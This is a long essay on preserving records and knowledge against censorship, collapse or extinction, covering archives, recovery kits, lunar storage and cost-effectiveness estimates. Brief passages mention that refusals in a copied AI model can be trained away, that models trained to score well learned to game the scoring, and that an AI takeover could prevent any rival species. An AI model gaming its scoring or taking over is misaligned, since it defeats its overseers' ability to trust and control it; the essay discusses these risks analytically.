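**Copies under rival governments.** Two copies in different countries are safer only if no single power can order both keepers to delete them. The Cambridge volunteers put their rescued files in DataLumos, a repository run from the University of Michigan, so their work in Britain produced another American copy. By contrast, a contributor to Henrik's list celebrates a rescued database of education research now held in several places, "only one of which is controlled by the government of the USA". The company storing a copy also matters, because under a 2018 US law American courts can order an American cloud provider to hand over data stored abroad.

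Storage is a small part of the cost. Harvard's copy of Data.gov takes up 16 terabytes, which would cost about $175 a year to store at Amazon's lowest list price from March 2025. A provider outside American control might charge more, and someone still has to negotiate with foreign libraries and check the files. Foreign governments also find some subjects unwelcome, so each copy should include material that its host would rather not have.

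**Public hashes.** If an archive had published a dated hash of every federal data set in January 2025, anyone could have shown by March which ones had changed, including those with altered numbers. Publishing hashes costs very little, but a hash can't show what changed, so someone also needs to keep the old file. Agencies also revise figures for good reasons, and a monitor that treated every revision as tampering would soon lose its audience. The monitor should ask the agency for a reason and publish the answer, or note that there was none, next to the two versions.

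Private individuals can hide copies that no institution would dare to keep. In the Warsaw ghetto, the historian Emanuel Ringelblum and about 60 others collected diaries, posters, ration cards and testimony, and buried them in metal boxes and milk cans. Only three of the group survived the war. They helped searchers find one cache in 1946, and builders found another in 1950, but the third is still missing. Private keepers bear the danger themselves, and their knowledge of where things are can die with them. In safer places, the usual problem is that volunteers hosting digital copies lose interest and turn off their computers.

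**Independent governance.** In 2025 Trump dismissed both the Archivist of the United States and the Librarian of Congress, so the leadership of a national collection can change suddenly. An archive is harder for any one government or funder to control if its board members come from several countries, no funder provides more than, for example, a quarter of its budget, and nothing can be deleted without the consent of custodians under different governments. These safeguards slow decisions, which can do real harm when a court rightly orders the archive to remove a stolen medical file.

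Some records should not be widely distributed, for privacy reasons. Under US law, the risk of exposing personal information is a reason to withhold government data, according to the University of Virginia Library's *Where's the data??*. In the Second World War, the Netherlands had unusually complete population registers that listed religion, and the German occupiers used them to find Jews. Dutch resistance members set fire to Amsterdam's registry in 1943 to save lives. A well-preserved record of who belongs to which group could help a future regime find people in the same way, and AI would make the search much faster.

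An archive can give copies of laws, published research and statistics that can't identify anyone to every institution that will take them. It can encrypt sensitive files and split the key among five keepers so that any three can rebuild it. If each keeper independently has a 10% chance of losing their part, the archive has about a 1% chance of losing the key. A regime that independently has a 10% chance of seizing each part also has about a 1% chance of getting the files. But nobody can recall encrypted copies if the encryption later fails, so the lists of people that would be most dangerous to expose should stay in one or two closed places. The archive can still publish a hash of each list to expose later edits. If it adds a secret random number to the list before hashing, nobody can use the hash to test guesses about who is on it.

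## Preparing records for survivors of a collapse, or for a later species

People who had permanently lost electricity could not read an encrypted file, but for a while they would still have many buildings, cars, tools and library books. Luisa Rodriguez, who has studied how civilization might recover from a collapse, calls this time the "grace period". In 80,000 Hours' interview collection *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), she says that if 99% of people died, stored food could last the survivors for years.

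Fuel, spare parts and artificial fertilizer would run out. In the same collection, David Denkenberger, an engineer who works on feeding people after disasters, estimates that losing industry would cut farm output roughly in half.

Survivors would also be short of specialists. Suppose K people in the world have a skill, and each independently has the same chance s of surviving. On average K × s of them live, and the chance that none do is about

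e^(−K × s).

If 99% of people died, a skill that 10,000 people have today would still have about 100 practitioners. If 99.99% died, leaving some 800,000 people, the skill would have one practitioner on average, with a 37% chance of having none. Rodriguez found a similar pattern when she counted chemists with doctorates. She also points out that the most useful knowledge is usually the most widespread. For example, far more people know that germs cause disease than know how to operate on a brain. But a hundred surviving chemists might be scattered over several continents with no way to find one another.

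### Whether survivors would recover anyway

In 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez drafted a detailed estimate of the chances of recovery, which she later published with a warning that parts were probably wrong. It considers a collapse so deep that the survivors' descendants have lost farming as well as industry. She is fairly confident that farming would return, because people in several parts of the world invented it independently once the climate settled after the last ice age. The industrial revolution happened only once, so it is harder to predict whether it would happen again. She guesses that industrializing from scratch would take about 10,000 years, and that leftover objects, books and memories would make it 3 to 90 times faster. Her optimistic range for recovery is 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic range is 1,000 to 33,000 years.

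Rodriguez disputes the common worry that the easily mined coal is already gone, noting that one American surface mine produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice what Britain produced in 1850.

She puts the chance of eventual recovery between 97% and 99.99%. To get this, she compares how long recovery would take with how often natural disasters might wipe out humans, which she assumes is once in 870,000 years. The calculation therefore leaves out wars, engineered diseases and the possibility that industry never returns. She has since become more worried about stagnation, mainly because extreme warming could make farming difficult for thousands of years. The philosopher Toby Ord told 80,000 Hours that some people put the chance of recovery at 99.9% and others put it at 10%.

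A special archive might add little if survivors would be likely to recover without one. The world has about 2.6 million libraries. Rodriguez counts some 80,000 in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and that have very dry regions, where books can last for centuries. Survivors could also take an engine apart to see how it works, and skilled people could teach others.

Lewis Dartnell, author of *The Knowledge* (2014), a popular guide to rebuilding civilization, is less confident in the libraries. He told 80,000 Hours in 2022 that their books explain how people do things now, which is too big a jump for someone starting with nothing. In his view, a useful guide would show how each step leads to the next, with several starting points for societies that had regressed to different degrees. He considers his own 300-page book a tiny part of what survivors would need.

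The history of concrete, which Rodriguez lists among the skills that people lost, suggests that written instructions may not be enough to preserve a skill. The Roman architect Vitruvius wrote down how to mix lime with volcanic ash for a mortar that hardens under water. Monks copied his text throughout the Middle Ages, but builders in western Europe made little use of the recipe. This weakens Rodriguez's argument that survivors today would do better because, unlike the Romans, they would have books.

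Existing books would probably be enough for hygiene, crop rotation and other things a few people can do by themselves. They are least likely to be enough for work that needs a chain of trades, each supplying the next.

### From a diagram to a working generator

A small electric generator is a good test, because survivors would need one to run almost anything else. (An electric motor is nearly the same machine in reverse.) The principle fits on one line. If a coil with N loops of area A spins f times a second in a magnetic field of strength B, its peak voltage is

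2π × f × N × A × B.

A coil of 200 loops, each 5 by 10 centimeters, spinning ten times a second in a magnetic field of 0.1 tesla produces about 6 volts, enough for a flashlight bulb.

The coil needs 60 meters of copper wire. A smith can make it by pulling a copper rod through smaller and smaller holes in a hard steel plate. A one-meter rod 8 millimeters thick becomes 64 meters of wire 1 millimeter thick. If each hole reduces the cross-section by a fifth, that takes 19 pulls. Copper hardens as it stretches, so every few pulls the smith has to heat it to a dull red to soften it. A manual can give the hole sizes and the number of pulls, but a beginner will snap a lot of wire before learning how dull the red should be, or how the wire feels just before it breaks.

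The smith also needs the steel plate. Someone has to forge it and harden it in a furnace, and someone else has to build the furnace from bricks that can stand the heat. Other parts of the generator depend on their own chains of tools and materials.

| Part | What a reader can learn from a page | What takes practice | Shortcut while scrap lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire | Hole sizes and when to soften the copper | Judging the heat and the pull | Wire from the walls of houses |
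| Insulation | Wrap the wire in cotton and varnish it | Winding tightly without leaving a bare spot | Wire that still has its coating |
| Magnet | Which steel to use and how to magnetize it | Hardening steel without cracking it | Magnets from loudspeakers |
| Shaft and bearings | Sizes and clearances | Making the shaft round and straight | A bicycle hub |

Goods that sell for 99 pence are cheap only because a huge industry makes them, but Dartnell found it hard not to assume that they must be easy to make.

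For decades after a collapse, the sensible way to generate electricity would be to take an alternator from a wrecked car. Rodriguez mentions that civilians in the Bosnian War built floating generators this way. But a car alternator usually needs a little current from a battery to start generating. It also has to spin more than a thousand times a minute, whereas a large water wheel may turn only ten times. Survivors who didn't know this could think a good alternator was broken and throw it away. Two sentences on a label would prevent that, so a guide to using scrap may save more time per page than a guide to making everything from ore.

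Written instructions can sometimes replace a teacher. Rodriguez notes that in the 1980s a machinist built a whole metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal, and that other people have since done the same by following a series of seven books. Those readers had probably all seen a lathe, though, and could ask someone when they got stuck.

Skills can also fade over generations. If only a few people learn a craft, none of them may become as good as their teacher, so each generation does it slightly worse. Rodriguez gives the example of islanders in Vanuatu who lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes. Her other example, that some Tasmanians forgot how to make fire, is disputed. A society of a few thousand people would do better to train several apprentices in each of a few essential trades than to try to preserve every trade.

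Experiments could replace much of this guesswork. In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropy, asked for proposals for "civilizational recovery drills", in which people would try to rebuild key technologies with only the tools and knowledge that survivors would have. The fund closed later that year when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, collapsed. Dartnell tried several times, without success, to get a television series made on the same idea. Organizers of a modest version could give ten people a scrapyard, a draft manual and a month to light a bulb, then rewrite the pages where the group got stuck.

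### A model of collapse and recovery

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated ten possible futures for civilization over 1,000 years, with 200 runs of each. A civilization starts with a stock of resources, R₀, and uses up a fixed amount every year. It collapses when the stock runs out or when a random disaster strikes. It is then inactive for some decades, after which its stock returns to

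r × R₀,

where r is the recovery fraction, and the cycle starts again. Technology grows a little in each active year, and a separate number, c, sets the share of it that survives a collapse.

The civilizations were active for 38% to 100% of the time, depending on the scenario, and in seven of the ten scenarios they collapsed in every run. Blanco and colleagues report that the rate of resource use and the recovery fraction had the most influence. They suggest that "recovery kits", collections of essential knowledge like the one in Dartnell's book, would help by raising the recovery fraction.

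That doesn't follow from their equations. The recovery fraction sets how much of the resources are restored, while c sets how much technology survives, and technology affects neither resources nor the timing of a collapse. The lowest-scoring scenario, a low-impact rural society called Living with the Land, starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. It then alternates between 100 inactive years and 24 active ones, because each recovery restores only a tenth of the original stock, which lasts 24 years.

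| Change to the scenario | Share of 1,000 years active |
|---|---|
| None | 0.38 |
| All technology survives each collapse, instead of a fifth | 0.38 |
| The recovery fraction doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.48 |
| The inactive period halves, from 100 years to 50 | 0.48 |

A library that saved every technology would therefore change nothing in this model. Blanco and colleagues left c out of their sensitivity test because its effect was negligible, but under their equations the effect must be zero. They acknowledge that a real society's resources depend partly on its technology, and that the model lacks this link.

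A seed vault, another of the paper's examples, fits the recovery fraction better, since seeds are a resource. A library fits better as a way to shorten the inactive period. The paper partly supports this, because it connects that period with how quickly survivors can understand what they find. At least in the Living with the Land scenario, the length of the inactive period matters more than the recovery fraction. Cutting the period to five years, the shortest tested, raises the active share to 0.87, while raising the recovery fraction to 0.8, the highest tested, increases the share only to 0.70.

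A funder can't use any of these numbers to estimate how much good a kit would do. Blanco and colleagues chose the values to fit each scenario's story, and they state that the values for collapse and recovery are "not based on empirical observation". But judging by the model, the quantity to measure is how many years a kit would save, and a recovery drill could provide some evidence of that.

### A kit that people could use

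Storage no longer limits what goes into a kit. Ezell, Lazarian and Loeb (2022) estimate in *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* that 30 million books and 84.5 million journal articles would take up about 145 terabytes, which would fit on 1,445 M-Discs for about $29,000. But nobody could find anything on the discs without a working computer, and most of the material wouldn't help a village that is short of food. A kit should start with a small part that works without power and add the rest in layers. The sizes and power needs here are approximate.

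| Part | Contents and size | Power | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed core | 2,000 pages in the local language | None | Damp, fire, or people burning it to keep warm |
| Tools and samples | Magnifier, thermometer, measuring tools, wire-drawing plate, seeds | None | Theft, and seeds that die after a few warm years |
| Offline library | English Wikipedia with pictures (110 GB) and 20,000 manuals (200 GB) | 5 watts for a tablet | Dead batteries, and memory that loses its data |
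| Small AI model | 8 billion parameters (5 GB) | 40 watts for a laptop | As above, plus plausible wrong answers |
| Power supply | A 100-watt solar panel and a battery | Provides about 300 watt-hours on a sunny day | The battery wears out in five to ten years |

The printed core should begin with what keeps people alive in the first year. The idea Dartnell would most want to pass on is that invisible living things cause disease, and he would add instructions for making glass and a simple microscope so that readers can see them. The next page could explain how to treat severe diarrhea, which used to kill huge numbers of people through dehydration. The patient drinks six level teaspoons of sugar and half a teaspoon of salt dissolved in a liter of clean water.

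A translator who swapped the two amounts would make the drink dangerous, so a nurse who speaks the language should check every version. At ten cents a word, translating 2,000 pages of 300 words each would cost $60,000. AI can do it for far less, but people still have to check the translation. Printing costs about $100 a copy at five cents a page. Each edition also needs local content, because farmers in Mali and Norway grow different crops and have different scrap to work with.

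One sunny day's power from the solar panel could run the tablet for 60 hours, or the laptop for seven or eight. Kiwix, a nonprofit that packages websites for offline use, already offers Wikipedia this way. The AI model is more useful than its size suggests, because a person who can't read could speak to it, or someone could ask what is wrong with a pump without knowing the name of the broken part. But it may also swap the amounts of sugar and salt, so it should show the library page that each answer comes from, and people should look up doses only in the printed core.

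The electronics are mainly tools for the first decade. While they work, survivors can use them to train apprentices and to copy out the pages that their children will need. The software has to start after years without an internet connection. Some programs stop working when they can't contact their maker's servers, and others reject security certificates that have expired. The 80,000 Hours interviewer Rob Wiblin raised the same worry about tractors that need online updates. A kit maker can test for such failures by setting the clock forward 20 years and disconnecting the network.

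Survivors also have to know that the kit exists. Blanco and colleagues mention this problem, and a sealed bunker makes it worse. Most kits would be better kept in rural schools and clinics, where people would use them now and replace worn parts, with a sealed spare stored nearby. Denkenberger adds that a $20,000 shortwave radio can reach across an ocean, and that a worldwide backup network would cost only a few million dollars. Those scattered chemists could use the network to answer questions from people whose manuals hadn't helped.

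### Knowledge that could cause the next catastrophe

A fuller archive could do harm. If people's own technology destroyed civilization, a record of that technology might lead a rebuilt society into the same disaster. A very durable archive might do this to one civilization after another.

The argument for leaving material out is strongest for instructions that would help someone make a weapon. Survivors can restart farming without knowing how to make a virus more contagious, so they lose nothing if a kit omits that information. The same argument weighs against burying all 84.5 million journal articles unsorted in an unguarded place. A complete collection can stay in institutions that control who reads what. The AI model also requires care, because anyone who has a copy can train away its refusals. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues found that removing dangerous biology from a model's training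 data worked better than relying on refusals, because the model then contained much less dangerous information.

Leaving things out works less well for general science. A society that understood physics and chemistry would probably discover nuclear fission by itself, and the first bomb was built less than seven years after fission was discovered in 1938. Leaving out physics altogether would also remove the knowledge needed to build generators. A kit can still change the order in which people learn things, for example by teaching water power before coal, or vaccines before genetic engineering. Every such choice gives the compilers some power over a future society. A compiler who leaves out bomb designs may next want to leave out novels that glorify war, so the kit should list what is missing and why.

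Ezell and colleagues, by contrast, want the archive to record humanity's mistakes and the events leading up to the disaster, as an airplane's black box would, because people who understood what had happened might be more careful. This is plausible for the first few generations, but most people ignored Japan's tsunami stones, which gave clear warnings about a recurring danger. An ambitious ruler who reads a warning also learns that the weapon works, so the warning should describe the damage and the decisions that led to it but leave out the weapon's design.

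Staged access would let readers reach advanced material only when they had advanced tools. Tiny print already does this to a small degree, since reading it takes a microscope. An archive could also encrypt part of its collection with a deliberately weak key. In 1998 a purpose-built machine found a 56-bit key in less than three days, so a file locked that way would stay closed until a society had fairly powerful computers. But a society that can build such computers isn't necessarily wise. It may also be about to discover the dangerous material anyway, in which case the lock would gain it only a little time.

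Some people concerned with AI safety have proposed preserving alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. If a pandemic or a war ended civilization before anyone built very advanced AI, a rebuilt society might face the same problem centuries later and would be better off starting with today's results. A more ambitious version of the proposal adds remote, well-stocked havens where researchers could continue theoretical work while the rest of the world had no computers to build AI with.

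The archive is a much better idea than the havens. Ten thousand papers of 20 pages each would fit on 80 reels of microfilm, for about $8,000. A haven would need land, farmers and a food surplus. Its researchers could not test their theories on real models, and they might struggle to justify their work to neighbors who were short of food.

Much of this research makes sense only to someone who already knows how to train a large model, so an archive that explained all the background would also teach readers how to build AI. The archive should put first a plain account of what went wrong and which remedies failed, for example that models trained to score well learned to game the scoring. This account would help a society that builds AI by quite different methods, while teaching very little about how to build it.

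### Messages to another species

If everyone died, the next reader might be a species that has not evolved yet. Paul Christiano's *Could we send a message to the distant future?* (2018) sets out what a useful message would require. It would carry 100 megabytes, last 500 million years, and cost between $10 million and $100 million. A civilization as advanced as humanity was in 1900 should have more than a 25% chance of finding it.

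Christiano expects that preserving a buried message would be fairly cheap. Finding it is harder, because over 500 million years continents will move and mountain ranges will rise and wear away. He suggests burying about 100 full messages and 10,000 to 100,000 small maps showing where they are. If a civilization that found a map had an even chance of reaching a message, the project would need a 50% chance that someone finds a map. With 100,000 maps and independent odds, each map would need only about a seven-in-a-million chance of being found.

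But the maps could easily all fail together. If the senders were wrong about how the continents would move, every map would point to the wrong place, and finders who couldn't read one map couldn't read the others either. The bottom of Christiano's price range would also leave at most $100 to make and bury each map. One reader suggested using the Kursk Magnetic Anomaly, a vast iron deposit in Russia that later miners would probably want to dig up anyway, but it would be difficult to make a marker that stands out from so much natural ore.

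Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity's Data on the Moon*, argue for storing the record on the Moon instead of on Earth. The Moon has no weather or moving continents, and tiny meteorites wear away only 2 to 4 centimeters of its surface in 100 million years. Larger meteorites are a greater danger. A one-kilogram rock hits any given 10-by-10-meter plot about once every 25 million years, so the record should be buried a few meters deep. It would include human DNA, in the hope that the finders would bring humans back.

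Adding a small disc to a lander already going to the Moon would cost about $1 million, while a special lander with a drill could easily cost $1 billion. Turchin and Denkenberger admit that a single cheap disc would have a minuscule chance of success. The finders would also need a sign of where to look. For a pattern of craters to be visible through a one-meter telescope on Earth, each crater would have to be about 500 meters across, which would take a nuclear weapon or a projectile weighing thousands of tons. Smaller patterns would be visible only to a civilization that already had spacecraft. Humans built nuclear weapons 24 years before they walked on the Moon, so a warning stored there might be found too late.

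Ezell and colleagues instead propose a lunar archive for human settlers, with a laser link from Earth that could add every new book and journal article. The archive would help only if the settlement could survive without Earth. The writer Zach Weinersmith told 80,000 Hours that a Mars settlement would probably need around a million people to do that. The Moon is a poor place to keep records for survivors on Earth, and Turchin and Denkenberger think those survivors could probably rebuild most of civilization without a lunar archive.

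A message to another species makes sense only for some kinds of extinction. As Turchin and Denkenberger point out, if a new civilization can evolve on Earth, then humanity's extinction spared other complex life and probably happened before anyone built very advanced AI. An engineered disease that killed only humans would fit this description. But an AI that had taken over and stayed could prevent any rival species from arising, and it would probably find the message first.

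## Judging what preservation is worth for the long-term future

A million dollars could send a small archival disc to the Moon on a lander, digitize and translate recordings of perhaps fifty endangered languages, or pay a few scientists to work on preventing the kind of engineered disease that would make the disc necessary. The records could be read by anyone from the speakers' grandchildren to a species that hasn't evolved yet, so comparing these options requires a common measure.

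### Five factors

The expected value of a preservation measure is roughly

V = F × L × S × U × B.

F is the chance that the future the measure is meant for, such as a collapse with survivors, comes about. L is the chance that readers in that future would otherwise lack the material and be unable to recreate it. S is the chance that the new copy survives and they find it, U is the chance that they use it, and B is how much better off that makes them. Value for money is V divided by the cost. The triage rule for collecting, qⁿ × R ÷ c, is a short version that keeps L and treats everything else as equal.

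Each chance must be estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. Suppose half of all disasters are mild and half are severe. In a mild one, there is a 10% chance that every other copy disappears (L) and a 90% chance that the new copy survives (S). In a severe one, L is 90% and S is 10%. The new copy therefore rescues the material 9% of the time in both kinds of disaster. Multiplying the averages of L and S, which are both 50%, would give 25%. That is too high because the disasters that destroy the other copies usually destroy the new one too. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) warns generally against multiplying averages like this.

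The evidence is best for L, because the Pew study of dead links and Eve's survey of journal archives both measured something close to it. Aging tests and practice restorations give some idea of S over decades, but very little over millennia. Forecasts relevant to F can disagree by a factor of ten or more. Estimates of B rest mostly on judgment, although a recovery drill could show how much sooner people get a generator running with a manual than without one.

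Archives can count today's readers, but U also depends on uses nobody has thought of yet. People who kept runs of old newspapers for local historians could not have planned for language models trained only on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests such models on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, and finds that they get worse at predicting event descriptions starting around the date their training text ends. With *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a classical Chinese model, the change starts before 1840, because the court chronicles that dominate its Qing-dynasty text stop in 1820. A collection used this way needs both a cut-off date and a record of the years it actually covers.

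Modern text is a poor substitute for period text, at least for weaker models. *Chronologic* (2026) reports that models trained mainly on recent text could do worse than random guessing on some questions about the wording of period passages, and that extra training on period text helped one of them considerably. The strongest new models have partly caught up. On the benchmark's dating measure, Kimi K3 was off by 6.6 years, compared with 12.6 for Talkie-1930, a model trained on nineteenth- and twentieth-century text. But Kimi K3 presumably learned about the past from old texts too.

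### Christiano's 1/300

One of the most speculative measures is a message for any intelligent species that evolves after humans die out. In *Sending a message to the future*, Christiano (2018) estimated that spending about $10 million on this could reduce the badness of non-AI extinction by roughly 1/300. In *Could we send a message to the distant future?* he called this estimate a guess at what might happen "if all went well".

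Two remarks in Wiblin and Harris's interview *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (2019) allow a rough reconstruction. Wiblin described the benefit as a rise of one percentage point in the successors' odds of surviving, provided that the senders chose the content very carefully. Christiano thought it more likely than not that, if lizards survived, their descendants would eventually reach space. If E is the chance that successors evolve, M the chance that they find and understand the message, W the worth of their future compared with ours, and G the gain in their odds, then

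cut in badness = E × M × W × G.

With G at one percentage point, the other three must multiply to about a third. Values of 60%, 70% and 80% would do that, but the last two are just numbers that make the product come out right.

| Version | E | M | W | G | Cut in badness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 60% | 70% | 80% | 1 point | 1 in 300 |
| Message harder to find | 60% | 25% | 80% | 1 point | 1 in 830 |
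| Successors unlikely | 10% | 70% | 80% | 1 point | 1 in 1,800 |
| Message less helpful | 60% | 70% | 80% | 0.1 points | 1 in 3,000 |
| All three changes | 10% | 25% | 80% | 0.1 points | 1 in 50,000 |

A low value for E is quite possible. Toby Ord told Big Think that intelligence re-evolving is "a much smaller chance than people imagine". According to Centauri Dreams, the astronomer David Kipping calculated odds of only 3:2 that intelligence rarely emerges. The Space Review describes an older argument by the physicist Brandon Carter that humanlike life depends on several extremely unlikely "hard steps". But Kipping and Carter were both writing about planets where life starts from nothing. Lizards already have complex cells, limbs and brains, so Earth may be past most of the hard steps, unless the hardest is the one from clever animals to people who build telescopes.

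The 25% for M is Christiano's own later target for the chance that someone finds the message, and they would also have to understand it. He was fairly optimistic about that, because the senders could illustrate 10,000 concepts with a hundred pictures each. But that makes a million pictures, and the 100-megabyte message he had proposed would have room for at most 100 bytes per picture, barely enough for a crude line drawing. The message would have to be much bigger or contain far fewer pictures.

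G is the weakest input, because nobody has seen a civilization receive such a message. Christiano and Wiblin imagined sending advice to people in 1600 or 1700 and thought it would probably help, but Christiano said it was hard to know how much. G could be negative if the message sped up the wrong technology.

In the interview, Christiano also put the likely cost higher, at $100 million. Combined with the three changes in the table, this would make the message about 1,700 times less cost-effective than originally estimated.

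A $10 million project to prevent these extinctions would match the 1/300 if it lowered their probability from, say, 0.3% to 0.299%. It would also save the people alive at the time, which no message can do. Christiano said that work on AI risk would probably be better than the message, and that someone should study the message idea for a few months before anyone funded it properly. That study seems worth doing, since it might cost $50,000 and could show that the idea doesn't work.

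Turchin and Denkenberger list similar conditions for their lunar archive but don't multiply their probabilities. The catastrophe has to kill people but spare other life, no similar catastrophe can follow, a new civilization has to evolve or aliens have to visit, the message has to survive and be found, and the finders have to be willing and able to recreate humans. If each of these five conditions had a 10% chance, the chance of all five would be 1 in 100,000.

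They also point out that the finders would already be a civilization able to settle the galaxy, so bringing back humans would add much less than having one civilization instead of none. The exception is a message that helps the finders survive, which is the benefit Christiano was counting on. Turchin and Denkenberger give no figure for the overall value and don't claim their plan beats other ways of reducing extinction risk. That caution seems right, given how widely the results in the table vary.

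### Three measures compared

The formula is more useful for choosing between ordinary preservation measures. All the numbers in this table are invented for illustration. The benefit is in arbitrary points, and the futures can overlap.

| Measure | F | L | S | U | B | Cost | Points per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia on a solar-powered tablet in a big city, for survivors of a collapse | 5% | 0.1% | 30% | 50% | 1,000 | $1,000 | 0.0075 |
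| Tapes of a language with few speakers, digitized and translated, for scholars and descendants | 80% | 70% | 80% | 30% | 10 | $20,000 | 0.067 |
| A new timestamped snapshot of part of the web, for readers of a polluted record | 60% | 20% | 70% | 50% | 100 | $100,000 | 0.042 |

The tapes come out about nine times better than the tablet, even though an encyclopedia would help survivors a hundred times as much if it were the only one they had. The difference between the tapes and the snapshot is too small to be meaningful, given how rough the inputs are.

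Leaving out L reverses the ranking. The tablet would score 7.5, the snapshot 0.21 and the tapes 0.096. A funder who considers only how useful something would be will therefore keep paying for more copies of Wikipedia.

L also depends on where the readers are, because the number of copies within walking distance matters more to survivors than the number in the world. Thousands of people in a big city may have Wikipedia on a working device, while a remote village may have no one who does. If the villagers had a 20% chance of being without any other copy they could reach and read, the same tablet would score 1.5 there, more than 20 times as much as the tapes. The tablet overtakes the tapes once L passes about 0.9%.

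Some existing snapshots lack only a timestamp. Adding one has a smaller benefit than making a new snapshot, say 20 points instead of 100, because the pages are safe and only their date is in doubt. If there's a 50% chance that nobody else would timestamp them, and hashing the files and publishing the root costs $2,000, the score is about 1.05. On these assumptions, timestamping existing snapshots is a much better buy than the tapes or a new snapshot. It also needs to be done soon, because a later timestamp proves less.

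### What people would rediscover

L leaves out anything that readers could rediscover, and people have often made the same scientific discovery independently. Gregor Mendel published the basic laws of heredity in 1866, but hardly anyone took notice, and several other scientists arrived at them around 1900. If every copy of Mendel's paper had burned in 1870, genetics would probably have started at about the same time. *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, a forum post that asks for discoveries nobody else was close to making, notes that lists of multiple discoveries are much easier to find than lists of counterfactual ones.

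An accident can bring forward a discovery that others could have made later. In the early 1900s the French chemist Edouard Benedictus dropped a flask that cracked but held together because a film of dried collodion coated the inside. Nautilus' *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?* (2024) describes how he put the flask away until cars created a need for safer glass. By then other chemists would have had good reason to look for something similar.

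These examples are less reassuring about recovery from a collapse. *Measure for Measure* points out that scientists who work separately still share the background knowledge of their time. The botanists of 1900 had microscopes, journals and decades of work on cells. Survivors who lost all of that along with Mendel's paper might take centuries to rediscover his laws. The harm from losing a whole field is therefore greater than the combined harm from losing each of its papers alone.

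MacAskill, a philosopher who writes about the long-term future, uses three terms to separate these effects, and MacAskill and colleagues define them precisely. Persistence, T, is how long a state of affairs lasts if some event happens. If the event adds ΔT to that time and ΔV to the total value, then

contingency = ΔT ÷ T, and significance = ΔV ÷ ΔT.

Contingency is the share of the time that depends on the event, and significance is the average value of each added year. Multiplying all three gives ΔV.

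Suppose a rebuilt society lasts until 1,000 years after a collapse. A surviving manual gives it antibiotics in year 100 instead of year 300, when it would have rediscovered them. Antibiotics have a persistence of 900 years but a contingency of only 22%, because the manual accounts for just 200 of those years. An epic poem also reaches readers in year 100, and its contingency is 100% because nobody would have written it again. The poem's survival therefore adds 900 years of the poem, while the manual's adds 200 years of antibiotics. The manual does more good if a year of antibiotics is worth more than 4.5 times as much as a year of the poem, and it is surely worth far more.

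The comparison changes if the society lasts 100,000 years. The manual still adds only 200 years of antibiotics, while the poem has 99,900 years of readers, as long as people keep copying it. The poem could then match the manual's value if a year of having it were worth 0.2% as much as a year of having antibiotics. A longer future strengthens the case for saving things that nobody can rediscover, unless those 200 years without antibiotics would have put the society's survival at risk.

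| Material | Would people find it again? |
|---|---|
| Scientific laws | Probably, though perhaps centuries later |
| Observations of one-off events | No |
| Languages | No, once the speakers and recordings are gone |
| Testimony | No, though other witnesses may cover part of it |
| Art | No, though people will make other art |

Only some scientific knowledge could be recovered if it were lost. Scientists could measure gravity again, but they could not repeat the eclipses that Babylonian astronomers recorded. Modern scientists have used those records to work out how much the Earth's rotation has slowed. Turchin and Denkenberger doubt that languages are the most valuable thing to leave for a distant future. They may be right if the recipients are another species, but their view is less convincing if the recipients are the speakers' descendants.

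Losing a record can change the course of history if the record scores high on all three measures. The Digest, a sixth-century collection of Roman jurists' opinions, reached medieval Europe essentially through one manuscript. Scholars in Bologna began studying it closely around 1100, and it shaped the law of much of the continent for centuries. Without it, they would still have had other parts of Roman law, so its contingency was below 100%, but probably only slightly below for the detailed legal reasoning.

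Preservation would matter more if this century locked in values and institutions, as *Beyond Existential Risk* argues it might. A record that influenced which ones were locked in would then matter for as long as they lasted. Nobody can tell in advance which record that would be. This is a reason to keep a wide range of political and moral thought in circulation, but it offers little help in choosing between two particular books.

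### The case for spending the money elsewhere

Preventing a catastrophe protects all the records and the people who would read them. For anyone who cares only about humanity's odds of long-term survival, that is a decisive reason to put prevention first. The language tapes would have almost no value by that standard. Christiano thought the message to another species might compare well with more conventional work on extinction risk, but he still ranked it below work on AI risk.

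The first few thousand dollars spent on preservation can achieve a lot. An extra $20,000 might save most of what is left of a language, but it would hardly change a research field that already receives $100 million. Some preservation money would also never have gone to preventing disasters, since a national library can't spend its budget on vaccine research. A foundation that can fund anything and takes the long-term view should still spend most of its money on prevention, then look for preservation measures that are cheap, urgent and useful even if no disaster comes.

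Another objection is that the works people care about most already exist in countless copies. That is true of *Hamlet*, so its L in the formula is tiny, but not all famous works are so widely copied. The BBC wiped or threw away many of its 1960s recordings of *Doctor Who*, and dozens of episodes are still missing. NASA concluded in 2009 that it had probably erased the original tapes of the first Moon walk, which were sharper than the broadcast. Archivists should check where the best copy is before deciding that a famous work is safe.

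Advanced AI may also make storage so cheap that only losses before that point will matter. Suppose storage becomes that cheap in 10 years instead of 30. A set of neglected tapes with a 5% chance of loss each year would still have a 40% chance of disappearing before then, compared with 79% over 30 years. A well-kept collection with a yearly risk of 0.1% would have only a 1% chance of loss in those 10 years, so buying it a medium that lasts 1,000 years would achieve very little.

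The objection is therefore a reason to avoid expensive storage and collect records quickly. It also holds only if the AI arrives safely and people can still use it to look after their records. Turchin and Denkenberger see the same trade-off in waiting for better storage, because a catastrophe may come before the backup is made. The sensible compromise is to make a cheap copy now and replace it if something better appears.

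The most troubling objection is that helping civilization recover may also bring back its dangers, in which case B could be negative. Suppose a library brings recovery forward by 100 years but adds one percentage point to the chance that the new civilization soon destroys itself. If the civilization would otherwise last 10,000 years, the expected loss is 100 years, which cancels the gain. If it would last a million years, the expected loss is 100 times the gain. When a civilization could last that long, a record's effect on its safety can easily matter more than its effect on how soon it recovers.

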